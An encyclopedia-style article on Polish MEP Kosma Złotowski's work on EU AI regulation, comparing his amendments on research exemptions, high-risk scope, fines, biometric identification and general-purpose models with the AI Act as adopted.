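# Kosma Złotowski on innovation-friendly, lighter rules in the EU AI Act

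## Złotowski's role and how the AI Act was made

Kosma Złotowski is a Polish member of the European Parliament for Law and Justice, a national-conservative party in the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) group. Between 2021 and 2024, the European Union negotiated the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets requirements for artificial intelligence systems according to the risk they pose. Złotowski followed the bill for the ECR in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), one of the two committees that wrote Parliament's version, so the group negotiated largely through him on the Act's consequences for business.

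Złotowski wanted the EU to have a law on AI. In the ECR Group's June 2023 statement, *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations*, he accepted that technology "will always move faster than we can control it" but still called for a legal framework. He asked for lighter duties within the Act, above all for small firms and researchers, and for limits on how public bodies use AI.

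### Career

Złotowski, born in 1964, comes from Bydgoszcz, a city in northern Poland. He studied Polish philology at the University of Warsaw and has worked as a journalist. After the local elections of 1994, the new city council chose him as mayor, and he held the post for a year. From 1997 to 2001 he sat in the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, for the centre-right alliance Solidarity Electoral Action. He joined Law and Justice in 2002, came third in that year's mayoral election and returned to local politics as a city councillor. In 2005 he won a seat in the Senate, the upper house. He lost it two years later, although he received almost 87,000 votes, up from about 60,000 in 2005.

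Złotowski first ran for the European Parliament in 2004, when he received 4,264 votes but did not win a seat. He became a member ten years later. His official profile, the European Parliament's *Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI*, listed him in November 2026 as a Quaestor (a member who helps look after colleagues' administrative affairs), a full member of the Transport Committee, and a substitute on several other committees, including IMCO and the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI). Much of his legislative work concerns transport. Parltrack's *26 Shadow reports of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI*, a list on an independent website that compiles Parliament's records, includes reports on lorry drivers' working conditions, road safety and aviation, as well as AI.

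### What a shadow rapporteur can do

The committee handling a bill appoints one member as rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's changes to the text and leads the negotiations over them. Every other political group may name a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill on its behalf. A shadow tables amendments, negotiates compromise wording with the rapporteur and the other shadows, and advises the group's members how to vote. Shadows may also join Parliament's team in the trilogues, the closed talks with the Commission and the Council, which represents the national governments.

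As a shadow rapporteur, Złotowski could take part in the negotiations but had little other power. He could not veto a text or insert a sentence without a majority, and he could not oblige other ECR members to follow his advice. The group held fewer than a tenth of Parliament's seats.

The meetings matter because members are reluctant to reopen a text afterwards. In a plenary debate in October 2020, the German Social Democrat Tiemo Wölken urged colleagues to reject late amendments to his report on digital services, partly because, he argued, the shadow rapporteurs could have discussed those points in their own meetings (European Parliament, 2020).

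This way of working also makes authorship hard to trace. A compromise amendment merges proposals from several groups without listing their names. Any group that votes for it can then say that its demands are in the text, even if other groups made the same demands. Amendments tabled under a member's own name are better evidence of what the member wanted, although assistants and interest groups often draft them. To find out what the member won, one has to compare those amendments with the text Parliament adopted.

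### The three reports of October 2020

Złotowski was working on AI before the Commission had proposed any law on it. On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, all based on reports from JURI. They concerned ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, according to *EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*. None was binding. The Commission normally proposes EU legislation, and Parliament was telling the Commission what it wanted to see.

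The liability report is the one on which Złotowski had a formal role. Parltrack lists him as one of six shadow rapporteurs in the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI), where the rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. Two other ECR members, Geert Bourgeois and Robert Roos, followed the report in the Internal Market Committee (IMCO) and the Transport Committee.

Parliament adopted the liability resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable care. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. These operators would also have to carry insurance, much as car owners do. Operators of other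 AI systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they were not.

Złotowski tabled 23 of the 588 amendments that Parltrack counts on this file. Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2014(INL)* runs deleted and inserted words together, so some readings are uncertain. It is still clear enough that several of these amendments were harder on firms than Voss's draft, which is surprising for a member who later argued for lighter duties.

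Voss had proposed capping total compensation at €10 million for deaths and injuries arising from one operation of a system, and at €2 million for damage to property. Złotowski replaced the maximum with "not less than". Read literally, this wording would make a liable firm owe at least €10 million for any injury, which he can hardly have intended. He may have meant to set a minimum for the cap itself, as in the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which let governments cap a producer's total liability but not below a set sum. On either reading, firms could have faced larger claims than under the draft.

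He made other changes in the same direction. He apparently cut the threshold for some property claims from €500 to €100 and lengthened one time limit from 30 years to 40. He wanted to stop producers from excluding their liability by contract, even with other businesses or public administrations. Where Voss's draft stated that specific adjustments and very few new provisions would be sufficient to deal with AI, Złotowski's version stated that they would "not be enough" and that the rapid emergence of AI called for a revision of liability rules across the Union.

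In the lighter parts of the package, Złotowski asked the EU to consult the member states before legislating and to hold a broad public debate to avoid "unjustified fears" of the technology. He also proposed a fast-track risk analysis for new AI products, with procedures as simple as possible. In his version of one recital (an explanatory clause), the mere operation of an autonomous system is not sufficient ground for a claim.

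One amendment suggests how he reconciled the two sides. It calls legal certainty essential to the dynamic development of AI, and adds that users need to be sure that insurance covers any damage and that they have a legal route to redress. On this reasoning, clear liability helps innovation because people adopt a technology more readily if they know who pays when it fails.

Złotowski lost on the points that are easiest to check. Parliament kept maximum amounts in the resolution. It also asked the Commission to review the list of high-risk systems at least every six months, while he had wanted a review every three months. The amendments also matter for his later record because he rejected a separate EU law on AI liability in 2025.

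Złotowski had a smaller part in the ethics report. Its rapporteur was Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, according to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), and other committees contributed opinions. Złotowski does not appear among the Legal Affairs Committee's shadow rapporteurs, but Parltrack's *31 Shadow opinions of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI* lists him as shadow rapporteur for one of the opinions. It was almost certainly the Transport Committee's, because all the amendments in Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2012(INL)* went to that committee.

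Most of those eleven are about the social effects of automated transport. Złotowski warned that self-driving cars would be too expensive for many people to own, which would create a need for a public system offering access to them. He asked the Commission to consider the effects on transport workers whenever it assessed AI legislation, and wanted money for infrastructure so that poorer regions would not miss out.

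The amendment most relevant to Złotowski's later positions concerns enforcement. The draft opinion called on the Commission to explore giving an existing EU agency the power to enforce the rules and impose sanctions, and he proposed deleting that paragraph. In a separate amendment, he asked the Commission to work closely with the member states on designing and enforcing the standards.

Parliament adopted the ethics resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). Parliament asked for a comprehensive framework of ethical principles and legal obligations. According to Parltrack's summary, each member state would designate an independent public body to monitor compliance, and the Commission or EU agencies would coordinate. National supervision fits what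 Złotowski had asked for, but his request was an amendment to one committee's advisory opinion, and nothing connects it to the outcome.

The intellectual property report dealt with patents, copyright and trade secrets. Its best-known demand, as summarized in the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, was that only humans should count as inventors, since AI should not have legal personality. Złotowski had made the same point about legal personality in one of his liability amendments. But Parltrack's lists of his work as a shadow rapporteur include neither this report nor an opinion on it, so there is no basis for saying he had a part in it. The published vote totals for the three resolutions do not identify individual members, so they do not show how he voted.

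His colleagues' speeches cannot be taken as his views either. In the plenary debate on the three reports, Dace Melbārde, a Latvian member of the ECR, argued that the EU should turn to "soft law solutions", meaning non-binding instruments. Złotowski's liability amendments, however, started from a binding regulation and made it stricter in places.

### What the AI Act contains

The Commission's eventual proposal, the AI Act, mostly sets conditions that a system must meet before it reaches the market, whereas the liability resolution concerned who pays after harm has happened. As adopted in 2024, the Act has four main sets of rules.

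The AI Act bans some uses outright, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, manipulating people so that they come to significant harm, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. The police may not use real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places, except in a few listed cases.

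High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its use is listed in an annex to the Act. The list covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing, border control and the courts. A listed system may fall outside the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

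The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and design the system so that a human can oversee it. It must also assess whether the system complies with the Act before selling it. The organisation using the system has fewer duties, which include human oversight and keeping logs. Most of the argument about burdens on small firms is about these requirements, since much of the work is the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand.

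Transparency duties apply more widely. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Their providers must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. Most AI systems fall under none of these headings and face very few obligations. The AI omnibus, an amending regulation adopted in July 2026, simplified and delayed parts of the Act.

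### From proposal to law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal already contained the bans, the high-risk class and the transparency duties, but no chapter on general-purpose models. It also provided for regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which firms develop and test AI with an authority's guidance before marketing it.

In Parliament, IMCO shared the bill with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The ECR's shadow rapporteurs were Złotowski in IMCO and the Dutch member Rob Rooken in LIBE. Parltrack also lists Złotowski as shadow rapporteur for two other committees' opinions on the bill. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the committees were still negotiating, and Parliament then added rules for what it called foundation models.

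The two committees voted on 11 May 2023. In the ECR Group's *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, Złotowski was pleased that the compromise included "ECR proposals" such as regulatory sandboxes and measures for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The claim is somewhat overstated, because the Commission's text had already included sandboxes for two years. In a statement the following month, the group referred more modestly, and more plausibly, to "strengthening the role" of sandboxes.

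The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. According to the European Parliament's minutes, *Artificial Intelligence Act ***I (vote)* (2023), Tudorache then asked for the file to go back to the committees so that negotiations with the other institutions could begin. The position was not yet law, and Parliament's negotiators had to give up some of it in the trilogues that followed. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. The Council approved it in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

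Piotr Müller, another Polish member, was the ECR's shadow rapporteur in IMCO for the AI omnibus, as Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* reported. Złotowski no longer had the file, so the group's 2026 amendments are not necessarily evidence of his own views.

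## Fewer duties for small firms, research and testing

The lighter rules Złotowski asked for were fewer and cheaper duties within a binding law. This differs from self-regulation, in which companies write their own codes and no authority can fine them for a breach. It also differs from having no AI law and relying on existing rules for data protection and product safety.

### The 2023 statements

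Złotowski set out this position on 13 June 2023, in Parliament's debate on its version of the Act. According to Parliament's record, he spoke in Polish on behalf of the ECR. He said that digitalisation could be an effective medicine for many of humanity's problems, but that AI, like any medicine, also had side effects. He argued that people needed to understand the risks and also see that AI could bring far more benefits than problems. For that, he wanted EU regulation and a global partnership on trustworthy AI.

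Złotowski said the ECR's priority was to balance the new administrative duties for companies, especially small and medium-sized European technology firms, against the protection of consumers and citizens. He thanked the rapporteurs for finding a "delicate compromise" and wanted the rules as soon as possible because AI was already here and people had to be able to control and understand it.

Almost everyone in the debate could have agreed with this. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal in the Renew group, also warned against overregulation and praised the stronger role for regulatory sandboxes. Her Danish colleague Karen Melchior was pleased that open-source developers could experiment "without being buried in paperwork".

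Złotowski made a more distinctive economic argument in the ECR Group's statement of 11 May 2023. He argued that a shorter working week was realistic only if Europeans became more productive, and that AI tools could make them so, but he gave no figures. He also hoped that the law would address the "extreme views" and calls for distrust that had followed the spread of AI, although he expected it to need review and updating. As in his 2020 work on liability, he treated regulation as a way to help people accept the technology.

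In the ECR Group's statement of 14 June, Złotowski called Parliament's text a good starting point for further amendments, especially in areas crucial to innovation. Elsewhere in the statement, the group counted incentives for AI research and support for technology SMEs among the demands that Parliament had met.

He had been blunter in one of the European Parliament's annual debates on SMEs, held while members were working on the Act. He asked colleagues to reduce SMEs' administrative requirements, and the resulting costs, "to a minimum".

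### The 2022 amendments

Złotowski's amendments show more precisely which duties he wanted to reduce. Parltrack's *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) covers three sets: one for the Transport Committee, one for the Legal Affairs Committee and one for the two lead committees, IMCO and LIBE. Many of the 272 are the same proposal tabled two or three times. Agence Europe reported that the lead committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022.

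His usual co-signatories in the lead committees were four other ECR members: Eugen Jurzyca of Slovakia, Vincenzo Sofo of Italy, and Patryk Jaki and Adam Bielan of Poland. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023) gives the signatories of each amendment and the order of voting. On that list, the amendments on research, the definition of AI and the high-risk class all "fall" without a separate vote if the committees adopt the compromise on the same articles, so there is no separate result to show how much support he had.

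The Commission's proposal had no general exemption for research. Złotowski, Jurzyca, Jaki, Sofo and Bielan proposed one for AI systems developed or used exclusively for scientific research and development. In a second amendment, all but Sofo proposed exempting research and development that did not lead to a system being sold or put into service.

The final Act contains both ideas. The exemption for scientific systems is almost word for word the one Złotowski tabled alone in the Legal Affairs Committee in March 2022. The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company can build a recruitment tool in its laboratory without meeting the high-risk requirements. Once it tries the tool on real applicants, the Act's rules on real-world testing apply.

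Złotowski did not invent these exemptions. In the Legal Affairs Committee's amendments (European Parliament, 2022), Hahn and two colleagues proposed a nearly identical sentence on research activity. The Council had been discussing very similar wording since November 2021, and Złotowski may well have taken his from there.

A wider definition of AI brings more ordinary software under the Act. The Commission defined an AI system as software that uses any technique on a list and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included machine learning, but also logic-based and statistical methods that programmers have used for decades.

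Złotowski and the same four co-signatories added that the software would have to display intelligent behaviour, act with some autonomy, and infer how to reach its goals using models built from data. In a related amendment, he apparently removed logic-based methods from the list.

The Act's final definition of AI has no list of techniques. It requires a system to operate with some autonomy and infer from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to what Złotowski asked for. But the recitals still count logic-based approaches as AI when they involve inference, and exclude only systems that follow rules written entirely by people.

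Under the Commission's proposal, a system was high-risk if its intended use appeared on the Act's list. Złotowski and the same four colleagues wanted to require that the system also pose a risk to physical health and safety or to human rights. With Jurzyca, Jaki and Bielan, he also proposed removing from the high-risk class any system that only makes a recommendation, if a person has to turn that recommendation into a decision.

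The second proposal would have exempted a large part of the class. Software that ranks job applicants usually leaves the final choice to a recruiter, and a credit score may go to a bank employee. But a recruiter with 500 applications may never look beyond the top 20, so the software in effect rejects the other 480.

The Act's exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks covers far fewer systems. Software that ranks job applicants, for instance, normally profiles people and so remains high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption is closer to Złotowski's first proposal than to his second, but the change cannot be credited to him because the European Parliament's voting list has 13 amendments to the same paragraph, from nearly all parts of the political spectrum.

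Two smaller amendments to the duties themselves resemble the final Act quite closely. The Commission had required training data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large dataset meets. Złotowski added "to the best extent possible", and the Act contains the same qualification. The Commission had also let banks include the Act's risk management in their existing procedures. He proposed, in Parltrack's version, that any provider whose system already needed a risk assessment under EU law could skip a second one. The Act now lets providers combine the two processes if other EU law already requires them to manage risks internally.

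Some of his amendments would have given companies more work. Under one, anyone who used AI to evaluate people, or to recommend information, goods or services to them, would have had to tell them. It covered all AI systems and made no exception for small firms, so an online shop with automated recommendations would have needed a notice. In the final Act, the comparable duty applies only to certain high-risk systems. Another amendment made users solely responsible whenever they departed from a system's instructions. That would have helped developers but hurt their customers, including the many small firms that buy AI rather than build it.

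### Small firms and sandboxes

Złotowski often spoke about SMEs, but his amendments contain little about them. The Commission's proposal already had an article giving small providers priority access to sandboxes and lower fees for conformity assessments. Parltrack lists no amendment from him to that article.

He proposed changes to the article on sandboxes, but Parltrack's copies add no words to the Commission's text, so he can only have deleted something, and the copies do not show what. The main change to the sandbox rules in the final Act is that every member state must have at least one, alone or jointly with others, which the Commission had left optional. His amendments contain no such requirement. The ECR may have pressed for it in the negotiations, but the texts he signed do not visibly support the group's claim to have strengthened sandboxes.

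The final Act's rules on credit scoring are stricter for small firms than the Commission's proposal, which did not treat a scoring system as high-risk if a small provider built it for its own use. Złotowski kept this exception and added another for small loans to buy movable goods, such as household appliances. The final Act includes neither exception, so a small lender that builds its own scoring tool has to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems. The Act exempts only systems that detect financial fraud, which Złotowski had also wanted to keep out of the high-risk class.

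As adopted in 2024, the Act helps small firms in several other ways:

- SMEs with an office in the EU have priority access to sandboxes if they meet the entry conditions, and normally pay nothing.
- A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive a fine under the Act for what happens in the sandbox. It is still liable for harm to others.
- The authority's report on the project can later help the firm to show that its system complies.
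- SMEs may provide the technical documentation for a high-risk system in a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up.
- Microenterprises, meaning firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, may simplify parts of their quality management system.
- Assessment bodies must take a firm's size into account when they set their fees.

Most of this makes it easier for a firm to show that it complies, but leaves the requirements themselves unchanged.

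### Fines

For most companies, the Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In March 2022, according to Parltrack, Złotowski proposed halving every figure for fines in the Commission's text.

| Infringement | Commission, 2021 | Złotowski, 2022 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% | €35 million or 7% |
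| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

He made this proposal in the Legal Affairs Committee but did not repeat it in the lead committees, where he asked instead that a company already fined under EU data protection law face no further penalty under the AI Act. Under the final Act, authorities only have to take into account earlier fines for the same conduct.

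For SMEs, the Act caps fines at the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. Suppose a firm with 40 employees and an annual turnover of €10 million sells a high-risk system without the required documentation. Under the general rule, the maximum fine would be €15 million, one and a half times its turnover. Under the SME rule, it is 3% of turnover, or €300,000. For a banned practice, the maximum would be €35 million under the general rule and €700,000 under the SME rule.

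Złotowski's amendment would have protected this firm far less than the Act does, because he kept the higher amount as the limit for everyone. The maximum fine would have been €10 million, the firm's entire annual turnover. A small firm would probably have paid much less than the limit, since the Commission's text also required authorities to consider a company's size. Large companies had more to gain from his proposal. One with a turnover of €10 billion would have faced a maximum of €200 million instead of the Act's €300 million.

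The SME rule excludes firms just above its size limits. EU law defines an SME as a firm with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A company with 300 employees and a turnover of €60 million is too large, so its maximum fine for most infringements under the 2024 text is €15 million, a quarter of its turnover. Companies of this size are called small mid-caps. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), Parliament's position on the AI omnibus included support for them.

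### Hahn's objection

On 12 March 2024, the day before Parliament approved the final Act, Hahn objected that large technology companies would cope with the remaining bureaucracy more easily than SMEs. She did not oppose regulating AI either, and had praised Parliament's version nine months earlier.

She objects because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing, documenting and assessing one high-risk system costs €200,000, that is 2% of annual turnover for the firm with €10 million and 0.002% for a company with €10 billion. The larger company probably also has lawyers and compliance staff already, and can spread the cost over many more customers.

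The help for SMEs reduces this disadvantage without removing it. A firm that obeys the rules still pays for the testing, and a lower maximum fine matters only if it breaks them. Simplified documentation saves some writing, but the firm still needs to check its data and design the system for human oversight. A sandbox offers free advice, but places are limited and taking part uses staff time. Hahn seems to be right about small firms that sell high-risk systems, but her point does not apply to every small firm, since most AI systems are not high-risk and bring few duties under the Act.

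Złotowski's proposal to exempt systems that only make recommendations would have helped small firms more than the Act's special rules for SMEs, because a system outside the high-risk class avoids nearly all of the compliance cost. But it would also have exempted the largest companies' systems, and people turned down for a job or a loan would have lost the Act's protection whenever a human formally made the decision. Złotowski did not propose a general exemption for small providers, which would have kept the duties on large companies but left people unprotected whenever the software came from a small firm.

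## Limits on state use of AI, biometric identification and general-purpose models

Złotowski wanted firm rules for the state's own use of AI. In the ECR Group's statement of May 2023, he said public authorities had to "take the utmost care" that people could understand decisions made with AI and that the process was transparent. According to the ECR Group, in June he called for a framework that would hold public institutions accountable as well as companies.

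Złotowski returned to the subject on 12 March 2024, in the debate before the final vote. According to the European Parliament's record, he said in Polish that the EU needed clear criteria for assessing the safety of products and services that use AI. He also called for a list of banned uses, especially where public institutions use the technology, but did not say which uses he meant. The Act already contained such a list, so he was defending it rather than asking for more. Some of the bans mainly affect the state. For example, the police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling that person.

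### Decisions by public authorities

The Commission wanted the companies that provide high-risk AI systems to register them in a public EU database, but did not propose that the authorities using them register too. In his 2022 amendments, according to Parltrack's copy, Złotowski proposed that public authorities register each use of an AI system before it began. He did not restrict this to high-risk systems, so a town hall might have had to register even a low-risk tool such as a spam filter. Under the final Act, public authorities must register their use of most of the high-risk systems on its list. Police, migration and border authorities do so in a section that the public cannot see.

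He also wanted anyone who made an important decision with the help of a high-risk system to explain that decision. A welfare office that refused a benefit would have had to state, along with the decision, what part the system had played, which personal data it had used and how to complain. If the office gave no explanation, the applicant could have asked for one and would have been entitled to an answer within seven days. Authorities could have withheld an explanation where necessary to fight crime. The Act gives people a similar right to an explanation, but only if they ask for one, and it sets no deadline.

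This amendment is hard to reconcile with his proposal to take systems that only make recommendations out of the high-risk class. If software advised a welfare office to refuse a claim and an official then made the decision, the software would not have counted as high-risk. The applicant would have had a right to be told that the office had used AI, but no right to an explanation under his amendment. Different people may have drafted the two texts, but together they would have protected the public much less than his statement of May 2023 suggests.

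He was also cautious about impact assessments, in which the user of a system works out beforehand whose rights it could harm. In his version, users "may conduct" one, so the assessment was voluntary. Parliament's 2023 text made it compulsory for users of high-risk systems. The final Act requires it from public bodies and some private companies, such as banks that score borrowers.

On social scoring, however, Złotowski was stricter than the Commission, which had proposed to ban public authorities from scoring people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated context. He apparently added preferential treatment to the ban, so it would have covered a city that gave well-behaved residents faster access to housing, even if it punished nobody. The Act as adopted bans only harmful treatment, but it applies the ban to private companies too.

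### Live and retrospective identification

The most contested limits on the state concerned remote biometric identification. In real-time identification, a system compares the faces of passers-by with a database while the camera is running, so the police can stop someone on the spot. In retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post" identification, the police search recorded footage, for example to identify someone who robbed a shop or attended a demonstration.

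A full ban on live biometric identification prohibits it for any purpose, while a ban with exceptions lets the police use it for certain searches. Even a narrow exception affects many people, because a system looking for one missing child with live cameras has to scan everyone who walks past.

In 2021 the Commission proposed to ban real-time identification by the police in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and finding people suspected of serious crimes. Złotowski left the exception for imminent threats unchanged, kept the one for victims, and added one for "searching for missing persons", especially minors and people with conditions that affect their memory or communication. But Parltrack marks the exception for suspects as deleted, both in his Legal Affairs Committee amendments and in those for the lead committees.

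Złotowski's version would have let police use live face recognition to look for a missing dementia patient, but not for a murderer on the run who posed no imminent threat. It also required any use to respect fundamental rights fully, and let each government decide whether to allow real-time identification at all.

Złotowski kept the Commission's approach of classing retrospective biometric identification as high-risk rather than banning it, but in the Transport Committee he weakened one of the safeguards. The Commission wanted two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Złotowski would have required this only where human oversight had a proven benefit. The Act keeps the two-person check, but EU or national law can waive it for police, migration and border authorities if the check would be disproportionate.

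### The vote of June 2023

Rob Rooken, the ECR's shadow rapporteur in LIBE, opposed both real-time and retrospective identification in public spaces. In the European Parliament debate of 13 June 2023, recorded under the Irish title *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023), he argued that exceptions always lead to more exceptions. He said they begin with terrorists, missing children and serious crime, then extend to other suspects, and gradually put everyone under surveillance. Rooken said he usually voted against EU legislation but supported this bill because it protected people's rights.

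Złotowski's amendments contained the kind of exceptions that Rooken rejected. He did not mention biometric identification in his two speeches or in the group's statements of May and June 2023.

The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, wanted exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, wanted them for missing children, terrorist attacks and serious criminals. He said that of the abducted children who do not survive, 76% die within three hours. His German colleague Andreas Schwab mentioned only missing children and terrorism, and said the EPP still wanted to ban total surveillance. Lenaers's figure is a reason for police to act fast, but it is not evidence that face recognition would help them find more children. Brando Benifei, one of the rapporteurs, said the cameras had no proven benefit for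 security.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens/EFA group, objected that courts always have thousands of people on wanted lists, so the police could use the exceptions all the time. He also claimed that up to 99% of the people such systems flag are innocent. That can happen even with a fairly accurate system. Suppose cameras at a railway station scan 100,000 people a day for one missing child, and wrongly match one passer-by in a thousand. The police would get about 100 false alerts a day and at most one correct alert. With only one wrong match per 100,000 people, they would get about one false alert a day, which they could easily check.

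More accurate technology therefore weakens Breyer's argument about false alerts but not Rooken's argument, because a system that never makes a mistake is also a better tool for following everyone.

Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* describes a dispute between the EPP and four other groups, the Social Democrats, Renew, the Greens and The Left. Its summary of the dispute does not place the ECR on either side. The next day Parliament rejected an amendment to allow exceptions and backed the full ban on real-time identification by 335 votes to 235, Euronews (2023) reported. It then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*.

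Rooken did not get everything he wanted. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) explains that Parliament's text still let the police use retrospective identification to prosecute serious crimes if a judge authorised it.

It is unclear how Złotowski voted on the EPP's proposal. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists the votes on the article containing the bans but not how each member voted. His own amendments suggest he supported the proposal, since they allowed live searches for missing children and for people planning terrorist attacks. But he had just praised the rapporteurs' compromise, which the EPP's proposal would have reopened.

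### What the police may do under the Act

The trilogue agreement did not include Parliament's full ban. Svenja Hahn, the Renew negotiator, said in March 2024 that Parliament had been unable to win it against the member states, but had added important legal hurdles. The table shows when the police may use real-time identification in public places under each text.

| Purpose | Commission, 2021 | Złotowski, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
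|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims of crime | Yes | Yes | No | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation |
| Finding missing persons | Children | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finding suspects | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years | No | No | Shorter list of crimes, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

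The Act allows a search for any missing person, as Złotowski had proposed, though nothing shows that the wording came from him. It also keeps the exception for suspects, which he had tried to delete.

A country that wants its police to use live biometric identification must first pass a law allowing it. The police may look only for specific people, and they need permission from a court or an independent authority for each search. In an emergency they can start at once, but must ask for permission within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

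The rules on retrospective identification are looser. When the police search footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request permission beforehand or within 48 hours. The offence does not have to be serious. They need no permission under the Act to identify an unknown suspect for the first time if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A search with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person is illegal.

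Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of The Left, rejected the final Act because it allowed biometric surveillance of citizens. She said the EU would do better to come second in regulating AI than to signal that spying on people was acceptable. In June 2023, her German colleague Cornelia Ernst had called for a complete ban on face recognition, including retrospective use.

Konečná is right that the Act permits surveillance. A live search for one suspect scans every passer-by, although the police may only look for the people named in the permission. Her objection is strongest for retrospective identification. If someone sprays graffiti during a demonstration, the police may run that person's face through a database without asking a judge, unless national law is stricter. They may not identify the peaceful demonstrators in the same footage, but the software could do so just as easily. The protection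 therefore depends on the police obeying the rule and on someone checking that they do.

### General-purpose models

Złotowski proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Under an article he tabled in both the Legal Affairs Committee and the lead committees, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. The duties would fall on whoever used the system for a purpose that the Act regulated, or built it into a product with such a purpose. This applied whether or not the system was open source. He did not mention general-purpose AI models in either of his plenary speeches on the Act.

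This view was common at the time. The Council had already discussed almost the same wording, as it had with the research exemptions. Dragoş Tudorache, the other rapporteur, also said that sellers of general-purpose systems would bear no "regulatory burden", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence Tudorache Benifei report extends list of systems*.

By June 2023 Parliament had changed course. The amendments that the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal made companies responsible for the foundation models they developed. Before selling a model, they had to:

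- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy;
- check the training data for bias and other problems;
- test the model's performance and security;
- write documentation for the firms that would build on it;
- register the model in the EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, also had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. These duties applied to both large and small models. Open-source models were not exempt, a point that Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* made about the committees' version.

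Tudorache told Parliament that there was "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on these rules. He was describing what the groups accepted in a negotiated text, so his statement does not establish that Złotowski had changed his mind since 2022.

The final Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data apply to all of them, though open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate other models. Providers of models in this tier must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

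The main disagreement was over which models should face stricter rules. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, argued that the Act managed systemic risks without burdening developers too heavily. Kim Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators. A fixed threshold based on the computing power used for training is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure what a model can do, and developers may find ways to build more capable models with less computing power.

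Złotowski's approach in 2022 would have suited the companies that build the models better than the small firms he wanted to help. If a firm with 20 employees built a recruitment tool on a large company's model, his article would have given the small firm all the duties for the finished tool. He proposed only a recital saying that the model's supplier "should cooperate, as appropriate", and a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Under the final Act, the small firm is still responsible for its tool, but the large company must tell it what the model can and cannot do.

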